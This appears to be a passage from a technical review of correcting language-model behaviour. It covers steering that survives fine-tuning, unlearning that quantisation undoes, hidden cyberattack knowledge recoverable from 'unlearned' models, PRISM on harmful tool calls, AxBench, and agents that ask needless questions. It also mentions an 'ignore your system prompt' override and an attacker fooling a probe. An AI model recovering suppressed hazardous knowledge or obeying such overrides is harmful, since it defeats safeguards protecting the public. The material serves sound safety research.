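Glass and colleagues tested whether their brevity edit, which stores steering in the weights, survives further training. They trained each of their five edited models (three Llama models, Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B) separately in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from 262,144 example answers in OpenOrca, a public dataset. In reinforcement learning, which ran for about 420 updates, the model wrote replies to prompts from another public dataset and a reward model scored them. Both kinds of training could change every weight, which Glass and colleagues consider the worst case for an edit. Neither dataset was designed to undo the brevity, and few examples directly contradicted it.

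Their measure of durability is preservation. If L is the mean length of the replies in tokens, then

P = (L_original − L_after) / (L_original − L_edited)

The numerator is how much shorter the replies still are than the originals after further training, and the denominator is how much the edit shortened them at first. A value of 1 means the whole effect remains, and 0 means none does. A value above 1 means the replies have become even shorter than the edit made them, and a value below 0 means they are longer than before the edit.

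Llama-3.2-3B originally averaged 82.2 tokens when asked for a brief answer. The edit reduced this to 53.2, and after reinforcement learning it was 54.6, so

P = (82.2 − 54.6) / (82.2 − 53.2) = 27.6 / 29.0 = 0.95

| Model | Original length | After the edit | After fine-tuning | P, fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | P, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
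| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 0.73 | 59.4 | 1.03 |

The mean preservation after fine-tuning is 0.73, but putting the mean lengths into the formula gives (107.8 − 68.6) / (107.8 − 60.7) = 0.83. Both are correct. The first weights the five models equally, while the second weights each model by how many tokens the edit removed from its replies. The edit removed 84.7 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B's replies, giving it 36 per cent of the weight in the second figure, and only 13.7 from Qwen's, giving it 6 per cent. The second figure is higher because Llama-3.1-8B's replies stayed short after fine-tuning and Qwen's mostly didn't.

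The three Llama models kept the whole effect or more, Qwen kept 29 per cent and SOLAR kept none, so neither average describes any of the five models well. Reports on durability should give the result for each model, and 73 per cent is not a reliable estimate for an untested model.

Qwen's preservation is low partly because its original replies were short. Fine-tuning added back 9.7 tokens, 71 per cent of the 13.7 that the edit had removed. The same 9.7 tokens would have been only 11 per cent of the edit's effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Glass and colleagues call Qwen a poor target for this reason, but they also warn against ignoring it. That warning is sensible, because the 95 per cent interval for Qwen's preservation is only 0.20 to 0.36.

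That explanation doesn't apply to SOLAR. The edit shortened its replies by 54 tokens, and fine-tuning lengthened them by 56. Glass and colleagues suggest that a model's architecture, original training data or starting behaviour might explain such differences, but they didn't test this. Reinforcement learning, however, left 96 per cent of the edit's effect on SOLAR. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer in general, because it used different data and a learning rate ten times lower than fine-tuning did, and Glass and colleagues advise against comparing the two.

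Preservation is also an imperfect measure, because it compares the trained model with an original that had no further training. If the training itself shortens replies, some of that shortening counts as preserved steering. Glass and colleagues checked this for reinforcement learning by giving the unedited models the same training. Their mean length fell from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens, compared with 59.4 for the edited models. After training, the edit therefore still shortened replies by 36.5 tokens, or 77 per cent of the original 47.1, even though the mean preservation was 1.03. In Llama-3.1-8B the edit's own contribution fell from 84.7 tokens to 53.9. Most of the effect survived, but less than preservation suggests. The paper reports no such control for reply length after supervised fine-tuning, so the values of 1.18 and 1.22 may partly reflect the effect of training any model on OpenOrca.

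### The edit stays when the behaviour returns

The obvious explanation for SOLAR's recovery is that training pushed the edited weights back towards their old values. To test it, Glass and colleagues compared the change made by the edit, E, with the change made by further training, U. If both are written as long lists of numbers, the share of the edit that training reversed is

−(U · E) / (E · E)

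Suppose an edit changes two weights by (3, 4). If later training changes them by (−0.3, −0.4), it reverses 10 per cent of the edit. If training instead changes them by (0.4, −0.3), it moves them just as far but reverses none of the edit, because that change is perpendicular to the edit.

Across all 20 runs, training reversed 0.09 per cent of the edit on average and never more than 0.79 per cent. The highest figure came from a parallel set of runs on a safety-related behaviour, where supervised fine-tuning undid 69 per cent of the effect on average, although only about 0.1 per cent of its examples opposed the change. In the brevity runs, Glass and colleagues also measured how far the edited matrices' output along the brevity direction had returned to its original strength. The recovery never exceeded 0.1 per cent, even in SOLAR, whose brevity had disappeared completely.

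Training did change the relevant weights. In the brevity runs, supervised fine-tuning changed the matrices 1.65 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones, relative to the original weights, but those changes did very little to undo the edit.

The old behaviour must therefore have returned through changes elsewhere in the model. Suppose a brevity signal has a strength of 2 in the original model and a later layer multiplies it by 0.6, giving an effect of 1.2. An edit that raises the signal to 3 raises the effect to 1.8. If training then lowers the multiplier to 0.4, the effect returns to 1.2, even though the edited weights haven't changed. Training could also change other weights so that they add a signal that lengthens replies. Glass and colleagues didn't trace which of these happened. They measured only the attention and MLP output matrices they had edited, so their figures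 would not have shown a change elsewhere.

Inspecting the weights therefore cannot show that a correction still works. In SOLAR, more than 99 per cent of the edit was still in place although its effect had disappeared. Across the 20 runs, the amount of the behaviour that returned correlated only weakly with how far the weights recovered along the edited direction (correlation 0.23, p = 0.32). Twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but so little of any edit was reversed that the weights would still be a poor warning sign.

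Glass and colleagues suspect that the recovered behaviour no longer depends on the original direction. If so, repeating the same edit would not restore the correction, but they didn't test this. They also didn't vary how much of the training data opposed the edit, or compare the edited model with one trained to be brief instead. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the result may differ in the much larger models that companies run.

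They also left out LoRA training, which is more common than training every weight. They expect the edit to persist in the weights under LoRA. This is true by definition while the adapter stays separate, since LoRA freezes the weights that contain the edit. The model's behaviour may still change, however, because the adapter can learn to counteract the edit. Where an operator can install a hook, Glass and colleagues recommend steering at run time, because an engineer can recompute the steering vector after each round of training.

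### Knowledge that returns after compression

Unlearning is training or editing that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or methods of cyberattack, and keep everything else. It is a hard test of durability because other people may want to recover the knowledge, and it may return even if nobody tries to recover it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that this can happen when someone quantises the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory.

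*QUAIL* (2026) explains this through rounding. In simple quantisation with N bits, the stored values lie a fixed step apart:

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2ᴺ

Quantization rounds weights between −0.5 and 0.5 to multiples of 0.0625 at 4 bits and of about 0.004 at 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.10 to 0.11, both values round to 0.125 at 4 bits, and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 0.102 and 0.109, so most of the change survives.

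If weights are spread evenly between the steps, a change of size δ smaller than Δ disappears with probability 1 − δ/Δ, which is 84 per cent in the 4-bit example. The other 16 per cent of the time, the weight moves a whole step, about six times as far as intended. Compression therefore leaves a sparse and noisy version of the original change. *QUAIL* argues that when enough weights round to the same values as before, the compressed model is practically the same as a compressed copy of the model before unlearning.

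Larger weight changes should survive rounding better. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* tried to produce them by raising the learning rate, which showed promise in keeping forgotten knowledge from returning but could also make the model worse. As a first attempt to limit that damage, the paper restricted unlearning to selected parts of the model. *KUDA* (2026), a newer method that changes the model's internal representations, seems to hold up better. After its models were compressed to 8 and 4 bits, their forgetting scores on two benchmarks stayed close to those of the uncompressed models. Some individual scores moved at 4 bits, but the forgotten knowledge did not consistently return. The 4-bit models did lose some general ability, which may just be an ordinary effect of compression.

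The rounding argument applies to any small weight change, although Glass and colleagues didn't test it on embedded steering. A merged adapter is probably more vulnerable to rounding than an edit to a few neurons, because it can spread tiny changes over a whole matrix, whereas silencing a neuron sets every weight in its column to zero. An operator who needs a compressed model can keep the adapter separate and uncompressed so that it isn't rounded, but it will still act on a model that compression has altered.

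### Testing removal by retraining

A model that has really lost a set of facts should have to learn each one again. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* tests for this by splitting the facts into two groups, T and V. After unlearning both, the experimenter retrains the model on T and tests it on V. If accuracy on V rises, the knowledge was probably still in the weights, since T didn't contain the answers. Retraining and testing on the same facts would be a poor test, because the model could have learned the answers from the retraining.

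This reasoning requires that T gives no clues about V, so the experimenters removed overlapping questions and questions that tested a skill instead of a fact. Their cleanest dataset consists of invented people with random birth years, so learning one person's birth year can't help the model work out another's. Retraining may still improve accuracy on V a little by restoring the model's ability to answer questions in this format. A useful control is to give the same retraining to a model that was never trained on the facts.

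The invented birthdays were not in any model's original training data, so the experimenters first had to add them by fine-tuning. According to a research summary listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tests on facts added this way may overestimate how robust unlearning is, compared with tests on facts from the original training. The dataset that best rules out guessing may therefore also be the easiest to unlearn, so a convincing test needs facts of both kinds.

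*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025), which uses the same split for its unlearning method, cites earlier evidence that ordinary training methods deactivate unwanted abilities without removing them. This fits the finding in *Compared to What?* that models quickly relearned facts that probes could no longer detect.

### Hidden knowledge in unlearned models

In November 2026, two studies questioned whether standard tests can show that a model has forgotten anything. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which models appeared to have forgotten information until the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, examined models' internals as well as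 their behaviour. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Anthropic examined public models that other groups had trained to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The study covered 23 models and used 1,987 multiple-choice questions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. On the standard test, accuracy fell towards the level of guessing while general performance held up, as it should after successful unlearning.

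Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the possible answers, using only questions that the original model had answered correctly. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of these questions. A correct answer can rank first for other reasons, such as more natural wording, so this result alone doesn't prove that those models kept the knowledge. The comparison also doesn't prove that the other nine models lost it, since they may have kept it in a form that the comparison didn't detect.

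In models changed by the methods that did best on the standard test, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity and stayed weak on other text. Their output added noise that disrupted the model's computation of the answer. This is much like gated steering stored in the weights. The disruption was concentrated on one subject, which explains why general performance barely changed.

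In some models, undoing the changes to a small group of these neurons brought lost answers back, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000 were enough for a partial recovery. Most of what produces the recovered answers was therefore probably still in the model.

Other methods, including gradient ascent (training that makes the unwanted answers less likely), left a different pattern. The model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it in layers near the end, and the damage spread to text on other subjects. In both patterns, the knowledge stayed in the weights but lost its effect, so a fairly small later change might be enough to expose it again. In SOLAR, by contrast, the correction stayed in the weights but lost its effect.

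The study covered public models, not Anthropic's commercial ones. Infobae notes that it didn't measure whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack. Inc. Russia adds that it doesn't prove that complete removal is impossible.

### Attempts at lasting removal

Some newer methods, described in *CIR*, train the model against a simulated attacker who tries to make it relearn the unwanted knowledge. Others look for the neurons or directions that carry the knowledge and remove them. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) edit the weights behind selected internal features, and report in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* that this removes knowledge of a concept more precisely and reliably.

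According to Infobae, the Anthropic Fellows' study suggests that a method which really erased dangerous knowledge might score badly on today's benchmarks. A fact is usually spread over many neurons that also help with other subjects, so erasing it would also damage harmless knowledge and lower the score. A method that adds a blocking signal avoids this penalty because it leaves the shared neurons mostly unchanged.

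Anthropic has tested a way to keep dangerous knowledge separate from the start. The method, called GRAM, directs what a model learns about a chosen subject into its own removable module during the original training. Anthropic trained a model on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Deleting a module removed the ability about as well as never training on that material, without hurting general performance. The removal also withstood retraining on a small amount of malicious data about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data beforehand.

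GRAM has to be in place before training begins, so it can't remove anything from a model that was trained without it. The developer also has to decide in advance which subjects might need to be removed. This is feasible for virology but much harder for a fault nobody expected, such as asking needless questions.

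## One fault corrected at several levels

Most studies of a correction use their own fault, models and tests, so it is hard to compare gated steering in one paper with an adapter in another. In October 2026, Zavattari and colleagues tried a prompt, gated steering and two kinds of LoRA adapter on the same fault, asking needless questions, in the same small agents. For example, when a user tells the agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam and only one draft is addressed to Sam, the agent asks which draft the user means.

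### The agents and the overseer

In each episode, the agent receives a one-line request and a list of three items with their attributes. It must reply with a single line that either names an item to act on or asks one question. The scenarios come in pairs whose prompts differ only in the item list, and the test software will not run if anything else differs. The clear version, in which only one item fits and the agent should act, measures the target effect, while the ambiguous version, in which the agent should ask, measures retention.

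A fixed rule stands in for a human supervisor. The experimenters built the scenarios, so the rule has access to the right answer and can mark each wrong reply and supply the correct one. For the evaluation, a program applies this rule but imitates a supervisor with limited time. It watches each episode with probability 1 − t, where t is a trust level that starts at 0.5. Trust rises by 0.1 after each watched episode without a failure, up to 0.95, and drops to 0 after each intervention. The main score is the burden on this overseer,

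B = (W + 2I) / N

where N is the number of episodes, W the number watched and I the number of interventions. Failures in unwatched episodes add nothing to the burden, so the study also reports total failures.

Two people, including the paper's first author, checked the rule's verdicts. The other annotator judged 60 episodes without seeing the right answers and agreed with the rule at a kappa of 0.90, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This annotator then judged 60 shuffled episodes from before and after steering, without knowing which were which. Steering reduced the need to intervene by 81 per cent according to the annotator and 87 per cent according to the rule. These checks support the verdicts, but nobody compared the burden score with the effort of a real supervisor.

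Only five of the thirteen model families that Zavattari and colleagues considered were suitable. The method needs a model that asks about some clear requests and acts on others, because its probes are trained on the contrast between the two. According to the paper's detailed list, three of the other families asked about every clear request, two almost never asked even when they should have, and three did not keep to the reply format. The suitable models were Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma 2 2B, OLMo-3-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Phi-4 14B. Phi-4 asked needlessly on about 36 per cent of clear requests, and the other four on 84 to 90 per cent. The results therefore do not cover models that always ask, which need correcting most.

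### A fault that needed no change to the model

Zavattari and colleagues first planned to study a different fault, the repeated questions mentioned in the first section. This fault turned out to come from the scaffold, whose second prompt left out the agent's own question, so the agent had no record of asking it. Adding the question to that prompt reduced the fault to zero on both models they retested.

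A weight edit might also have reduced the repeated questions, but without filling the gap in the prompt. It could also have stopped the model from ever asking twice, even when the user's answer was incomplete. Needless first questions have a different cause, because the prompt already contains everything the agent needs.

### Finding a direction that stops the question

For each layer, Zavattari and colleagues trained two probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt. One predicts whether the agent will ask, and the other whether the request is ambiguous. Steering then sets the activation's component along the first probe's direction to a chosen value, as in the ACE variant described earlier.

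They tried two values for the component. Suppose it averages 5 before a needless question and 1 before an action. The mild dose sets it to 1, and the strong dose subtracts the gap between the two averages (4) from that, setting it to −3.

At the best layer, the strong dose turned 72 to 100 per cent of needless questions in new episodes into actions, depending on the model. The mild dose, which moves the component to its natural value, turned 75 per cent into actions on Phi-4 but only 12 to 20 per cent on the other four models. The natural value was therefore rarely enough, much as Shih and colleagues found with function vectors. Random directions changed at most one decision in 74, but Zavattari and colleagues tested them only with the mild dose, which barely moves the activation along a random direction. A change as large as the strong dose in some other direction might therefore also stop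 the questions.

The best layer was between 55 and 81 per cent of the way through, depending on the model, so an engineer can't assume the best layer in one model will be the best in another.

The ambiguity probe found that, in all the families except Phi-4, the activations indicated a clear request even when the agent went on to ask about it. Pushing the activation further towards "clear" removed at most one of 74 needless questions on Qwen and none of 76 on Gemma. Training these models to detect ambiguity better would therefore probably not help, because they already detect it and the decision to ask doesn't depend on it. On Phi-4, the signal that a request was clear was much weaker before needless questions than before actions, so better detection might help there. This hypothesis still needs testing because only one model showed the pattern.

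### Gated steering and a prompt on Qwen

The gate opens only if one probe indicates that the request is clear and the other predicts that the model will ask a question. Steering then changes a single activation, at the last token of the prompt, and the model writes its reply without further steering. Zavattari and colleagues repeated the experiment with three seeds, refitting the probes and testing on 200 new scenarios each time.

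| Qwen2.5-3B, per 200 episodes | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total failures, unchanged model | 91 | 86 | 95 |
| Total failures, gated steering | 24 | 17 | 16 |
| Watched interventions, unchanged model | 67 | 65 | 72 |
| Watched interventions, gated steering | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Watched interventions, prompt instruction | 80 | 66 | 82 |

Gated steering reduced total failures by 74, 80 and 83 per cent. Total failures are a better measure here than watched interventions, which make steering look almost perfect. With the second seed, the overseer never intervened, but 17 failures remained.

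After steering, the agent still asked most of the necessary questions, but it asked 2 to 4 fewer out of about 93 and acted on ambiguous requests more often (11 times instead of 8, 8 instead of 6, and 9 instead of 5). The burden counts each such error the same as a needless question, although shipping the wrong draft is usually worse. If the failure totals also count them equally, these errors make up about half of the failures that remained after steering.

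The prompt included an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions. Interventions rose with every seed, although by only one with the second seed. This is good evidence that one obvious instruction did not work on this model, but much weaker evidence against prompting in general. A prompt with worked examples of clear and ambiguous requests would have been a stronger baseline.

On Gemma, a different direction worked better with the same gate. Zavattari and colleagues computed it by comparing the model's activations when instructed to always ask and when instructed to never ask. It reduced the burden by 89 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the probe's direction. The same kind of direction had almost no effect on Qwen. They conclude that the gate makes the correction selective and that the best direction depends on the model, so engineers should focus on the gate and try several directions.

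### A few layers or all of them

Steering needs probes and a hook for as long as the agent is in use, so Zavattari and colleagues also tried to train the correction into the model. For each model, they trained two LoRA adapters on the same examples with the same settings. The examples contained the rule's corrected reply where the agent had failed and, to encourage retention, the agent's own reply where it had done well. The narrow adapter covered only the layers around the point where steering worked, and the full adapter covered every layer. On Qwen, the narrow adapter covered layers 24 to 31 and had 3.3 million trained parameters, compared with 15 million for the full one.

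Before the runs, they set four conditions for success. Interventions had to fall by at least half, and so did the burden. The agent could lose at most 10 of about 100 necessary questions, and at most 5 points on a 50-item capability test. (As calculated earlier, 50 items are too few to detect such a loss reliably.)

On Qwen, the narrow adapter met all four conditions with every seed and reduced the burden by 84, 85 and 86 per cent. The full adapter reduced it by 86, 78 and 82 per cent but lost 14, 11 and 12 necessary questions, so it failed on retention each time. It also made the agent repeat questions the user had already answered in 15, 9 and 11 of 100 episodes. The prompt now included the agent's earlier question, so this time the repetition came from the weights.

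The difference in retention is smaller than "pass" and "fail" suggest. The full adapter exceeded the limit by only one to four questions. When Zavattari and colleagues retrained the narrow adapter with two new random seeds, both versions passed, but one was exactly at the limit. The repeated questions are stronger evidence that the narrow adapter was better on Qwen.

Both adapters reduced the burden more than gated steering did. On one shared set of scenarios, the burden was 0.385 with steering, 0.225 with the narrow adapter and 0.205 with the full adapter. However, the full adapter lost more necessary questions than steering did.

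### The opposite result on other models

The other four models showed the opposite of Qwen's result, to varying degrees. The table shows how many runs of each adapter met all four conditions.

| Model | Narrow adapter | Full adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3; lost 11 to 14 necessary questions |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1; never asked | 1 of 1; asked 11 more necessary questions |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3; lost 12 to 15 | 3 of 3 |
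| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3; lost 51 to 92 | 2 of 3; lost 15 in the other run |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3; mixed results | 3 of 3 |

On Gemma, the narrow adapter made the agent act on all 100 clear requests, but also on all 100 ambiguous ones. On models other than Qwen, the full adapter passed in 9 of 10 runs. Ordinary training across all layers was therefore the better default, although it needed a retention test.

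A software error almost distorted the OLMo-3 results. The test program attached the next speaker's label to the agent's reply, so it misread correct actions and made the unchanged model look worse than it was. This would have exaggerated the benefit of any correction. Zavattari and colleagues found the error by comparing the unchanged model's test results with its behaviour during data collection.

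Widening the narrow adapter step by step showed why it had failed on Gemma. With 3 layers, it could not learn the corrections. With 8 to 12, it learned them but never asked questions, even about ambiguous requests. With 18 of Gemma's 26 layers, it learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones. Learning the corrections therefore took fewer layers than learning when they apply, and an adapter with 8 to 12 layers would pass any test that contained only clear requests. On Qwen, 8 of 36 layers were enough for both.

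This is consistent with the idea from the section on adapters that a broad rule can be easier to learn than a narrow one. But extending an adapter to more layers also adds trained parameters, so the experiment does not show whether Gemma needed the extra layers or the extra parameters. Testing a higher-rank adapter in only 8 layers would help separate the two effects.

### Two rules that failed to predict the winner

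Zavattari and colleagues wanted to predict, before training either adapter, which one would work. Their first rule used the cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the direction derived from the "always ask" and "never ask" instructions. The similarity was 0.12 on Qwen, where the narrow adapter worked, and 0.52 on Gemma, where it failed. They predicted that a low similarity would favour the narrow adapter. OLMo-3 had the lowest similarity, 0.07, yet the narrow adapter failed and the full one passed.

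They then proposed that a narrow adapter would damage retention when steering worked best near the middle of the model, as it did on OLMo-3. Both rules correctly predicted failure on Mistral-Nemo, so the result there did not show which rule was better. For Phi-4, the first rule predicted that the narrow adapter would pass, and the second that it would lose too many necessary questions. Both predictions were wrong. In the first run the adapter lost only 9 necessary questions, within the limit, but it reduced the burden by only 28 per cent, too little to pass. Zavattari and colleagues stopped there instead of fitting a third rule to the same five models.

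Later runs make the Phi-4 result less decisive. In the second run, the adapter lost 11 necessary questions, as the second rule predicted, and in the third it passed everything, as the first rule predicted. The OLMo-3 result is still strong evidence against the first rule, because the narrow adapter failed with all three seeds. The evidence against the second rule is a much smaller difference. Neither rule is reliable enough to replace training and testing both adapters.

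### How failures can fall faster than the burden

In Phi-4's first run, the unchanged model made 28 failures. The overseer watched 61 of the 200 episodes and intervened in 10, so the burden was

B = (61 + 2 × 10) / 200 = 81 / 200 = 0.405

The narrow adapter reduced total failures to 10. The overseer then watched 48 episodes and intervened in 5:

B = (48 + 2 × 5) / 200 = 58 / 200 = 0.290

Failures fell by 64 per cent but the burden by only 28, which is why the adapter missed the 50 per cent target.

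One reason is that most of the failures it removed were in episodes the overseer did not watch, where failures did not count. The overseer had missed 18 of the original 28 failures and 5 of the 10 that remained, so 13 of the net reduction of 18 came from unwatched episodes.

Watching also accounted for 61 of the 81 points in the original numerator. If the adapter had removed every intervention but the overseer had kept watching as many episodes, the burden would have fallen by only 25 per cent. Watching declines slowly because each intervention resets trust to zero, and trust then takes ten watched episodes without a failure to reach its maximum. So a single intervention can add 2 points directly and several more through extra watching.

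The effect is especially large on Phi-4 because it asked few needless questions to begin with. Its original burden was 0.40 to 0.54, compared with 1.40 to 1.54 on Qwen, so a few episodes change the percentage a lot. Across three runs, the narrow adapter reduced Phi-4's burden by 28, 49.5 and 72 per cent, while total failures fell by 64, 61 and 91 per cent. The burden may matter to an organisation whose supervisors keep watching after an error, but total failures measure more directly whether the correction worked.

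### The proposed order of interventions

Zavattari and colleagues suggest trying a change to the scaffold first, then a prompt, then gated steering, and a weight edit last. Each step takes less effort and is easier to undo than the next. The order doesn't reflect which step is most likely to work, since the prompt failed on Qwen and both adapters reduced the burden more than steering did. The repeated-question fault is the best argument for starting with the scaffold, because changing the scaffold removed it completely.

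They leave open which measurements would let an engineer skip a step. The ambiguity probe is one candidate, since it might show whether a model fails to detect that a request is clear or detects it and still asks for clarification.

The tests have two weaknesses that matter for anyone who follows this order. The rule accepts any question about an ambiguous request, so a correction could make the agent's questions less useful and still pass the retention test. An attacker might also write an ambiguous request that the probe classifies as clear, and gated steering would then push the agent to act when it should ask.

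### Steering and LoRA on harmful tool calls

A model can refuse a harmful request in words and still issue the tool call that carries it out. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to reduce such calls by steering. They computed a direction from how the activation just before each reply varied with the share of harmful calls. They used separate scenarios to find the direction, choose the layer and choose the strength, and they rejected any strength that lowered the score on legitimate tool use by more than 5 points. The final test had 40 scenarios in five languages with four seeds, or 800 replies per condition. For the two larger models in the table, they computed the direction in a smaller model of the same family and converted it with a linear map fitted on harmless inputs.

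They also tested the unsteered model on the same harmful requests with a system prompt that told it to refuse unethical, illegal or harmful requests. This allows a comparison, though making it was not the study's purpose. The first three columns of numbers give the share of replies with a harmful call.

| Model | Unchanged | Steered | Unsteered, told to refuse | Change in legitimate tool accuracy from steering |
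|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.6% | 14.6% | 2.9% | −0.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 42.8% | 53.9% | −2.5 points |
| Ministral-3-14B | 18.6% | 10.9% | 0.8% | −0.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.4% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 0.0 points |

On three of the four models, the instruction left fewer harmful calls than steering did. Steering did better on Llama-3.1-8B, the model that followed the instruction least. This fits the earlier point that steering is more useful when a model does not follow instructions. The study does not report whether the instruction made the models refuse more legitimate requests.

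The size of these effects is uncertain because language models supplied all the labels and no person checked them. On Llama-3.1-70B, two judges disagreed on 59 per cent of 952 replies that might have contained a harmful call. The estimated reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge. All the judges found a reduction, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

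Bonás and colleagues compared steering with LoRA only on Qwen3.5-9B, where they measured how strongly each method could cause the fault, not correct it. The adapter's effect was about 17 percentage points smaller than the steering vector's, although the adapter had 43.3 million numbers and the vector had 4,096. The adapter preserved legitimate tool use better, with accuracy of 93.7 per cent, against 90.2 for steering and 92.6 for the unchanged model. But it changed the target behaviour less, so this does not show that it would have fewer side effects at the same strength. Also, a method that is good at causing a fault may not be equally good at removing it.

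### Prompts, vectors and adapters on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers. It compares methods on 500 concepts, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, which is low if any one of them is low. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary mean of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1.

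Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.741 for LoReFT, 0.615 for LoRA and 0.239 for a difference-of-means vector. Stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions, so a higher concept score did not always raise the total.

In a later study, Wu and colleagues used AxBench to test RePS, the method of training on pairs of replies described in the section on adapters. RePS also trains the intervention to have the opposite effect when reversed. The scores below for the two smaller models are averages over two sets of concepts.

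| Method | 2 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

LoRA and LoReFT beat prompting on the smallest model, but prompting led on the other three. The single vector also beat LoRA on average on models with at least 9 billion parameters, even though LoRA can make more complicated changes. This does not prove that adapters get worse as models grow. Wu and colleagues say a more thorough search for training settings might improve the LoRA and LoReFT results, and they used a different set of concepts and longer answers for the two largest models.

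Suppressing a concept is closer to correcting a fault than inserting a concept is. In this test, users asked for the concept and the model had to leave it out. A system prompt did better than the reversed vector on every model, scoring 1.26 against 1.03 on the largest. When users explicitly told the model to ignore its system prompt, the vector did better on the two largest models, because the instruction could override the prompt but did not remove the vector. On 20 concepts based on simple rules, the vector scored 0.87 and 0.73 on those models, against 0.43 and 0.28 for a system prompt placed before the request. Apart from prompts, Wu and colleagues tested only vectors for suppression, so these results don't show whether an adapter would do better.

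How someone chooses a direction can also change the ranking. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to describe activations using a few features from a large set, each with its own direction. These features scored poorly on AxBench. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled features using tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several of the sites, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, though prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one setting for all, so better labels may not explain the whole gain.

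Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept score of zero to some answers that matched the requested concept. A trial with students found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method, but the trial was too small to settle the question. People therefore need to check modest differences between methods on AxBench.

### Where the comparisons agree

All three sets of experiments suggest that the number of trained parameters poorly predicts what a correction will do. In *PRISM*, a single vector had a larger effect than an adapter with more than 10,000 times as many parameters. With RePS, a vector beat LoRA on the larger Gemma models. In the needless-question study, the smaller adapter preserved necessary questions better on Qwen but eliminated them on Gemma.

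The studies used very different prompts and tasks, which may explain why their results for prompting look contradictory. AxBench used a prompt that another language model wrote for each concept, and *PRISM* used explicit instructions to refuse. Both kinds of prompt specify what the model should do in every relevant case. Zavattari and colleagues report testing only one instruction, "Do not ask unnecessary questions", which requires the model to decide which questions are unnecessary. A better prompt might have worked on Qwen, but their ambiguity probe suggests that a model can also fail to use information it already has.

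The direct comparisons between steering and adapters cover models of up to 27 billion parameters, and those on needless questions go up to only 14 billion. The agents in the needless-question study chose among three items, and the AxBench tests used single instructions, so neither shows how these corrections perform in long tasks where one wrong decision affects the next. Those agents also always chose the most likely token, whereas many deployed models sample at random. None of the studies trained a corrected model further, so the adapter that performed best on Qwen might lose its effect after the next update.
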